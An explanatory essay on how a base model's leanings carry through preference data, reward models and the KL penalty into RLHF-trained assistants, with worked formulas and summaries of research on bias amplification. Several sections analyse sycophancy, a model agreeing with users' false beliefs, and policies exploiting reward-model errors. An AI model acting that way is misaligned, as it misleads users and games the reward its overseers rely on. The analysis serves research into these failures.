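# How a base model's biases carry through preference data and reward models into the aligned model

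## How preference training works and where a base model's bias can enter

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained as an assistant. The later stages, together called post-training, train it to answer questions. Much of that work relies on preference data, which records which of several answers somebody preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring model to those records and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

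*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data. Here, a bias is a systematic leaning in answers or scores that the intended standard does not call for. Preference training is meant to bring a model closer to what people want, but it may not remove these biases, because the base model or a close descendant of it is used at several points in the process.

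Whether a model counts as biased, and by how much, depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose a model, asked for short stories about a nurse, makes the nurse a woman in 80 stories out of 100. That is a bias of 30 percentage points if the developer wants an even split, but it may not be a bias if the developer wants the stories to mirror a workforce in which most nurses are women.

### One prompt from start to finish

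*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of the pipeline, used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The example below uses the paper's numbers and an invented prompt, "Write a short story about a nurse on a night shift."

A base model (GPT-3, in OpenAI's case) might continue that line with a story or, equally, with four more writing exercises, because such lines often appear in worksheets on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the story more likely. A contractor writes a good nurse story, other contractors write answers to other prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the examples and also did the judging in the next stage.

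The fine-tuned model then writes several nurse stories, called candidate responses. A contractor ranks four to nine of them, and each ranking is split into pairs, so nine stories give 36 comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single comparison is fairly noisy.

The reward model then learns to predict those choices. It is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. OpenAI removed that layer from its fine-tuned model and had the network output one number for the whole answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the replacement as a small linear layer. All the other layers start with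 the weights they had after pretraining and fine-tuning.

In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the model that will become the assistant. It starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model. The policy writes a nurse story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A developer can then repeat the process by collecting new candidates from the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to people's choices among them.

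### How choices become scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model scores one nurse story 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap of 1 means it predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will choose the first. If the annotator chose the first, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the scores together with a much stronger push.

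Over many comparisons, the gap between the reward model's scores for two kinds of answer approaches the log of the odds that people choose one over the other. A mild preference among annotators therefore becomes a consistent difference in score. If they pick the story with a female nurse 60% of the time when the two stories are otherwise equally good, a well-fitted reward model scores that story about 0.41 points higher.

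The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The scores therefore don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong.

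A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score would drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a particular story, that logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

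Two methods skip parts of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the reference policy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) calls this implicit reward modeling. Best-of-N skips policy training. The developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

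### Four routes for a bias

Annotators choose among candidate answers that a model wrote. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats it as typical for the candidates to come from the fine-tuned model that the developer is about to align. Lambert explains that developers do this because preference data works best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one. But a stronger bias in that model leaves fewer comparisons that could correct it. If the model writes a nurse as a woman 80% of the time and generates four candidates independently, all four nurses are women in 41% of cases, and the annotator's ranking can't show a preference about the nurse's sex. If the model writes a nurse as a woman 95% of the time, this happens in 81% of cases.

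Bias can enter preference data when annotators respond to features of a model's answer that have little to do with its quality. Lambert lists several that commonly do so, including prefix bias (the opening words have a disproportionate effect on the choice), a preference for length and certain formatting, and sycophancy (agreement with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false). The model and the annotator both contribute to sycophancy, because the model writes a flattering answer and the annotator rewards it. An experiment showing that people favour flattery therefore identifies a bias in annotators, and tracing the bias back to pretraining also requires measuring how readily the base model flattered users before preference training.

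A base model's bias can enter through the weights the reward model starts from. Preference data covering tens of thousands of prompts cannot determine how a network should score every possible answer. Where the data are thin, the scores most likely depend on associations already in the network. Christian and colleagues find that reward models' values differ depending on the language model they are built from, even when the preference data are identical.

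**The effect of the reference policy.** The penalty discourages every departure from the policy's starting point, good or bad. The best policy under the penalty is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, so a bias that doesn't affect the reward carries over unchanged. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed further training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, because the policy had been getting worse at standard language tasks. This tied the finished model directly to the original corpus.

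Three of these routes (the candidate answers, the reward model's initial weights and the pull toward the reference policy) depend on a starting model, which is seldom a pure base model. In InstructGPT it was the SFT model in all three cases. A bias that enters by one of these routes may therefore come from pretraining or from the few dozen people who wrote the example answers. If those contractors wrote "she" for every nurse, the reward model and the reference policy would both pick up the habit, and researchers who measured only the fine-tuned and final models could easily attribute it to the pretraining data. To tell the two sources apart, researchers need to measure the base model itself or run an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

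### Inheriting, amplifying, entrenching

A later stage can do several things to a bias it receives. Go back to the base model that makes the nurse a woman in 80 stories out of 100, with an even split as the standard, and suppose preference training follows. If the finished model still stands at 80, preference training has inherited the bias. If it stands at 92, preference training has amplified it. (At 60, it has removed two thirds of it, and the remaining third is inherited.)

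Preference training entrenches a bias when it makes the bias harder to remove later. Suppose the base model and the finished model both stand at 80, and the developer then trains each of them on the same thousand stories, split evenly between men and women. If the base model drops to 55 and the finished model only to 70, preference training has entrenched the bias without changing its initial size. Measuring both models on the same prompts is enough to detect inheritance or amplification, but detecting entrenchment also requires trying to remove the bias from both models and comparing the results.

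### Who does the labelling in 2026

People still choose between candidate responses, but they now make a smaller share of these choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. A language model reads two responses, often alongside a written principle, and picks one. Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Many newer teams collect no human preference data and instead use AI labels or a ready-made reward model.

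The largest developers still use human preference data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that post-training now often includes synthetic data written to fit a specification or constitution, but that human feedback remains central. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports using crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preference data among the post-training material. Lambert's impression is that frontier labs treat human preference data as a competitive moat, and that nobody has worked out the best balance of human and AI labels across all domains.

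AI labelling changes the four routes, but bias can still enter through each of them. The judge is a language model with its own pretraining history, so the second route now admits a model's bias instead of a person's. Lambert cites evidence that models favour their own writing. A ready-made reward model brings in the weights of whatever model its makers started from, which may be unrelated to the policy. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but low in bias and AI data is the reverse, though this depends on what counts as bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* defines bias as any departure of the AI judge's preferences from human ones, so a judge that perfectly copied the annotators' taste for flattery would count as unbiased.

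Some training now uses no preference data. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a software test, the developer can reward correctness directly, without an annotator who could be swayed or a learned reward model that could inherit a bias. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Questions of tone, values and whom to put in a story have no right answer, so the biases that concern most critics fall within the part of training that still relies on preference data.

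Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much preference data goes into a model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists preference data, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and synthetic data among the sources for Claude Opus 5, but does not give the amount of preference data or identify who supplied the labels. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives about as little detail on the Gemini 3 Pro family. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it. The nearest thing is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. This is partly because data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the data. Researchers who want to follow a bias from one stage to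 the next therefore work mainly with open-weight models and public preference datasets, and often train the reward models themselves.

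## Theory: why training tied to a reference policy keeps its leanings

The penalty for leaving the reference policy has an exact consequence. If training worked perfectly, it would end at one particular policy, and a few lines of algebra show which one. For a single prompt, the average reward minus the penalty is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

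Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$. Dividing everything by β doesn't change which policy is best, and since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the fraction:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total over all answers, $Z$, makes it sum to 1:

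$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective now equals $\log Z$ minus the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training can't affect $Z$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy rescaled by reward.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, base their argument on this formula, from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. They assume that the network can represent any distribution and that the optimizer finds the true maximum. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, which a real run may not reach.

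### Two answers and a perfect reward model

Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. (A can also be a whole class of answers, such as all stories with a female nurse, as long as every text in the class earns the same reward.) Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A, and the reward model has learned this perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is then the log of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

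$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, the trained policy's odds of writing answer A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that a person prefers A. If 60% of people prefer A, the preference odds are 1.5. A reference policy that writes A 80% of the time has odds of 4, so the product is 6 and the trained policy writes A about 86% of the time. With the same people and reward model, but a reference policy that writes A only 20% of the time, the product is 0.375 and the trained policy writes A about 27% of the time. The trained policy matches the 60% preference only if the reference policy splits evenly between the two answers.

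Xiao and colleagues call this gap an algorithmic bias. By their standard, a policy should give each answer in proportion to how often people prefer it. Earlier researchers had often blamed skewed outputs on reward models that overfit their data or that tried to fit varied opinions into a single score. In this example the reward model has neither fault, but the policy still doesn't match people's preferences.

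Xiao and colleagues grant that stopping training early reduces the bias somewhat, but point out that the target is still wrong. In the two-answer case, whether stopping early helps depends on which way the reference policy leans. A policy moving from 80% to 86% ends closer to 60% if training stops early, but one moving from 20% to 27% ends further away.

### What β changes

A smaller β weakens the pull of the reference policy, but it also raises people's odds to a higher power. With 60% of people preferring A, the formula gives these shares for A in the trained policy:

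| β | Reference gives A 80% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 86% | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 98% | 94% |

At β = 2, the policy stays mostly the same as the reference. At β = 0.1, the reference hardly matters, but the option that a 60% majority prefers gets nearly all the probability. No row gives 60% in all three columns.

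The β values used in practice fall near the bottom of the table or below it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. In its example, 80% of people hold one view and 20% another, and with β at 0.1 the best policy expresses the majority view 99.9999% of the time.

Where annotators have even a mild preference, the reference policy's leanings mostly don't survive ordinary training, at least at the optimum. In the earlier example, the model makes the nurse a woman in 80 stories out of 100. With β at 1, 80% of annotators would have to prefer a male nurse to bring the policy to an even split. With β at 0.1, 53.5% would be enough, and if 60% preferred a male nurse, the policy would write a woman only about 6% of the time.

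But if annotators don't care about the nurse's sex, the reward gap is zero and the policy stays at 80% for every value of β. So the leanings most likely to survive training unchanged are those that annotators have no preference about.

**Preference collapse.** A lopsided enough reference policy can also outweigh people's preferences. Suppose nine people in ten prefer A, but the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A about 8% of the time. If the reference policy never writes A, no finite reward can make the trained policy write it. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost ignores a minority preference. They use the term whether the cause is a lopsided reference policy or a small β with an even one.

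Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference policies are by drawing pairs of answers to the same prompts from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta. For most pairs, the reference model's relative probability of the first answer was close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains much of this. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. This makes the finding weaker evidence about opinions than it first appears. Two long essays with the same view can also differ enormously in probability, and a social bias depends on the total probability of all the answers that lean one way.

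**Other penalties.** The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, belongs to a family called f-divergences, which use different convex functions to measure the distance between distributions. Xiao and colleagues show that switching to another member of the family doesn't help. The best policy still equals the reference probability times a factor that depends on the reward, so two equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio. The other members are slightly worse by their standard, because they fail to match the proportions of people's preferences even when β is 1 and the reference gives every answer equal probability.

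GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself reduces variety, whichever algorithm optimizes it. They find this for both directions of the KL divergence, including when the penalty is weak and when several answers earn the same verifiable reward. The case of equal verifiable rewards extends the argument beyond preference data. If a program marks two solutions to a mathematics problem as correct, both earn the same reward, and under the usual penalty the trained policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy.

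### When the reward repeats the reference policy's leaning

So far the reference policy has entered only through the penalty. It can also enter through the reward, if people tend to prefer text that a language model would find likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to familiar findings in psychology, such as the tendency to like what one has seen before. They write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the log of its reference probability:

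$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\left(r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The reference probability now carries the exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$. It counts once because of the penalty and α/β times more because of the reward.

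Suppose people are otherwise indifferent between A and B, the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, and α/β is 0.5. Raising the reference odds of 4 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 8, so the policy writes A about 89% of the time. Without the typicality term, it would still write A 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or short stories, the policy moves towards those that were already most likely under the reference model.

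Lowering β normally frees a policy from its reference. Here it does the opposite, because α/β grows. With α fixed at 0.05, β = 0.1 gives the 89% above, and β = 0.01 gives an exponent of 6 and a share of 99.98%. How large α is in practice is a separate matter. (Zhang and colleagues' estimates are positive, but they come from log-probabilities per token and don't fit straight into a formula about whole answers.)

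The arithmetic also treats A and B as single texts. Sharpening works text by text, so a common class of answers spread over a thousand different wordings can lose probability to a rarer class with one stock wording. A model that usually writes women as nurses across many different stories could in principle move towards a single, often repeated story about a man.

Zhang and colleagues derive the extra term from annotators' taste, but the algebra would be the same if the term came from the reward model's own weights. If the reward model and the policy start from the same model, that model's probabilities could plausibly carry over partly into the reward model's scores, even if the annotators had no such taste. The values that Christian and colleagues traced carry over in much the same way.

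### Repeated rounds

When developers repeat the process, some penalize divergence from the previous round's policy. The reward then multiplies the odds again in each round. After $n$ rounds with an unchanged reward, the odds are the same as after a single round with β divided by $n$.

With β at 1 and 60% of people preferring A, a reference policy that initially chooses A 80% of the time rises to 86%, 90% and 93% over three rounds. One that starts at 20% rises to 27%, 36%, 46% and then 56%, so its original leaning has reversed by the fourth round. In the fifth round it reaches 65%, above the 60% of people who prefer A. If people are indifferent, a policy that starts at 80% stays there no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

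A typicality term removes that stability. With α/β at 0.5 and typicality measured against the original base model, the 80% rises to 89%, 94% and then 97% over three rounds. If typicality is measured against each new reference policy instead, as might happen when each reward model starts from the latest policy, it reaches 99% in the third round.

These calculations assume a fixed reward, but repeated rounds are usually meant to improve it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such rounds in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators. In each of four rounds, it labelled fresh answers to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from those labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy was then trained using the small model's scores as its reward. The researchers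 looked for over-optimization, in which the policy's score from the small reward model keeps rising while its score from the large one lags or falls.

Over-optimization fell from round to round, and the gains flattened after about three rounds. The best results came from pooling the preference data from all rounds and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. Restarting also keeps the SFT model as the reference, so the odds don't accumulate. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest policy and measuring the penalty from there, as in the sums above. That variant over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover, whereas restarting from the SFT model with the same way of sampling preference data improved every round. They attributed the failure to the policy's answers losing variety after so much optimization.

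The experiment is good evidence that fresh labels bring a reward model closer to its labeller, but Wolf and colleagues didn't measure inherited leanings, so it offers little evidence about them. The labeller was a language model, so any leaning it shared with the policy would have counted as accuracy. They also set β at 0.0001, which is so low that, at the optimum, a 60/40 preference would outweigh any leaning a reference policy could plausibly have. The experiment therefore barely tests the reference policy's influence.

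Retraining can also make a reward model worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that a policy that exploits an error in the reward model fills the next round's data with examples of that exploit, and that under some conditions retraining on this data reinforces the error. In a small simulation with a known right answer, standard training first approached the answer and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model often helped.

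Their test on a language model was more limited. Over 500 iterations, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote eight answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Only the reward model's last layer could change. A correction for the policy's influence on future reward models beat standard training in 63% of untied comparisons when it had access to the simulated annotator's true preferences, and in 55% when it did not. These results show that the correction helps, but they don't measure how wrong the uncorrected reward model was.

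The two studies are easier to reconcile than their main findings suggest. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old data, and they too did better with a larger reward model. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model learned from only the 50 most recent examples. Whether repetition corrects a reward model probably depends on how much old data is kept and whether the model can represent the right answer.

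### Taking the reference policy out

If the reference policy causes the distortion, one remedy is to stop penalizing departures from it. Xiao and colleagues ask what penalty would make the policy match people's proportions exactly, so that 60% support for A gives a 60% share of answers. Write $R(\pi)$ for the bonus that an answer earns as a function of its own probability. At the optimum, every answer must satisfy

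$$r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=\text{constant}$$

Exact matching requires $r=\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting that and integrating gives $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Training should therefore maximize reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference policy.

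This plain version fails for language. Nearly all the token strings a model could give as an answer are gibberish, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) reached about 2,344, against about 7 for standard training. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to text whose probability under the reference model is above some threshold, and keep the usual penalty below it. This restores readable answers, but it also makes training depend on the reference policy again. An unusual but sensible opinion may fall below the threshold along with the gibberish.

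The reported improvements are 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, measured as the reduction in divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of generated answers. For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match. A policy that put all its weight on an answer to which the reward model gave 11% would score about 2.2, and if the reward model gave that answer 21%, the score would be about 1.57. The 41% reduction (from 1.16 to 0.68) was the largest among the six combinations of model and β tested, and the smallest was 13%. None of these numbers compares the policy with people directly. The new method's answers were also longer than those from standard training and, by the paper's own entropy measure, less varied.

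Slocum and colleagues offer a compromise that separately weights the KL penalty's two effects, which are to encourage variety and to encourage text that is likely under the reference policy. With weight τ on variety and β on the reference, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\tau}e^{r/\tau}$. Setting τ to 1 and β to 0.1 gives A 63% when the reference gives it 80%, and 57% when the reference gives it 20%, both close to the 60% of people who prefer it. In practice, quality fell when τ was high, and they got their best results between the standard setting and full proportionality.

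### Is matching the right goal?

The case for matching is strongest when someone needs to know how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain cares whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the favourite doesn't show the split. Similarly, on contested political questions, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time presents a majority view as the only one.

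Matching the split among raters is a bad idea for questions with a right answer, and Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts without one. Noise is a harder problem. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that both teams trained on, and note that much of it is thought to be random error. If three raters in five pick the better answer and the others choose the worse one by mistake, a policy that matches them gives the worse answer 40% of the time. Exaggerating the majority preference then cancels some of the errors, as a majority vote would. Preference data usually doesn't record whether a 60/40 split comes from two groups with different preferences or from one group of hesitant people, so the right amount of exaggeration is unclear.

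Exact matching also applies to individual texts rather than the views they express, so without a reference policy to weight the texts, a view with twice as many equally good phrasings as another gets twice the probability. The proportions being matched are those of the labellers, who for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors. If labellers pick the story with the female nurse 60% of the time, perfect preference matching makes the nurse a woman in 60% of stories, still ten points above the even split the developer wanted.

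## Theory: when optimizing a learned reward makes a bias stronger

Training leaves a bias unchanged, at least at the optimum, if annotators have no preference about it. If the reward responds to the bias, training can weaken or strengthen it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training strengthens it. Their main case is a model that agrees with a user's false belief, but much of the argument applies to any behaviour an answer can show.

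The analysis begins with the optimal policy derived above, which is the reference policy with each answer weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their formulas have $\beta r$ where the ones below have $r/\beta$.)

### The change as a covariance

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees and 0 if it corrects the mistake. The average of $g$ is then the share of answers that agree, and the first theorem gives the change in that average between the reference policy and the optimal policy:

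$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The proof starts with the average of $g$ under the optimal policy, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]\right)/Z$. The numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

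The covariance is positive when the answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. The behaviour can therefore spread even if annotators don't like it, as long as the starting model's answers that show it tend to score well. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case in which annotators had no preference for a bias, but the model's biased answers were also its better ones. Keeping the best of 16 answers raised the biased share from about 20% to 60%, and training with PPO or DPO raised it from 19% to 100%.

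For a yes/no behaviour, the formula becomes

$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is how often the reference policy agrees with the false belief, and $p^*$ is how often the optimal policy does. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is $m_1$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ over the correcting ones.

For example, suppose a reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting answer, as it would if 73% of annotators chose agreement. With β = 1 and the correcting answers' score set to zero, $m_0$ is 1 and $m_1$ is about 2.72. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, $Z$ is 1.52 and the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points, so the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. If the reference policy agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward adds about 3 points and the trained policy agrees 5% of the time.

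The same annotator bias therefore has a larger effect on a model that already leans that way. Two developers with different starting models could buy identical preference data and fit identical reward models, and one would get 24 extra sycophantic answers per hundred while the other got three. The bias from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning determines how many biased answers the annotators' bias can reinforce, so the effects of the two biases don't simply add up.

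The size of the increase depends on how often the model agrees with the user before optimization. With the reward above, the increase is largest when the model starts at about 38%. A model that starts at 90% rises only to 96%, because it gives few correcting answers to begin with. A low starting rate gives much less protection when β is small. With β at 0.1, the top of the range Slocum and colleagues describe as usual, and only 60% of annotators preferring agreement, a model that starts at 2% ends at 54%, and one that starts at 30% ends at 96%. Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the model is confident regardless of what the user believes, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. That is safe to say for β = 1, but not for a β as small as 0.1.

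### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

To connect the reward to what annotators chose, Shapira and colleagues turn to the case of a heavy penalty. When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$p^*-p\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. Agreement grows if Δ is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

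Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can show whether annotators prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the log of the odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, each pair's log-odds equal the agreeing answer's reward score minus the correcting answer's, so the statistic equals Δ.

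Δ can be negative even when most annotators prefer agreement, because a few lopsided comparisons can have log-odds large enough to outweigh the rest. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. The other 10% are embarrassing (say, an answer containing a made-up biological process by which muscle becomes fat) and win only 1% of the time, which gives log-odds of −4.60. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower on average, and under a heavy enough penalty the policy becomes less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

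The example offers only limited reassurance because the simple condition holds only under weak optimization pressure (large β). With the same annotators and a model that starts at 30% agreement, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. It rises to 37% when β is 1 and to 96% when β is 0.1. This happens because exponential weighting can reduce the weight on the embarrassing answers only to zero, while the weight on the plausible ones can keep growing. Once the embarrassing answers have almost no weight, their low scores no longer reduce agreement.

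Shapira and colleagues also construct an example of the opposite reversal. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time will agree 39% of the time after optimization with β at 2, but only about 1% of the time with β at 0.5, because the lower β strongly favors the few corrections that score 5. So at the β values developers use, whether agreement rises or falls depends mostly on whether the highest-scoring answers agree or correct. The gap between the two groups' average scores is a guide only when their scores are spread in a similar way.

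**When annotators don't fit the model.** Real choices rarely follow Bradley–Terry exactly. People may prefer A to B and B to C by margins that don't add up to their preference for A over C. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the gap Δ is at least the mixed-pair statistic minus an error term. The error term is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, divided by $\delta(1-\delta)$, where every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities run from 10% to 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the statistic must exceed 0.56 to guarantee a positive gap. A 64% preference for agreement on every pair would give about that value. Below 0.56, the gap could be positive or negative. In their four-answer counterexample, the statistic is 0.32 and the gap is slightly negative.

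The theory allows for two reasons why annotators would favour agreement, though direct evidence on this comes from studies of annotators. They may like a supportive tone even when they don't share the belief expressed in the prompt, or they may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that if shared misconceptions explain much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues similarly that independent errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, while a systematic shift in judgement caused by the rater's state can reach the reward model and then the policy. It notes that the size of this effect in real systems remains unmeasured.

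### Best-of-N and the experiments

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Keeping the best of $N$ answers changes the average of $g$ by

$$N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

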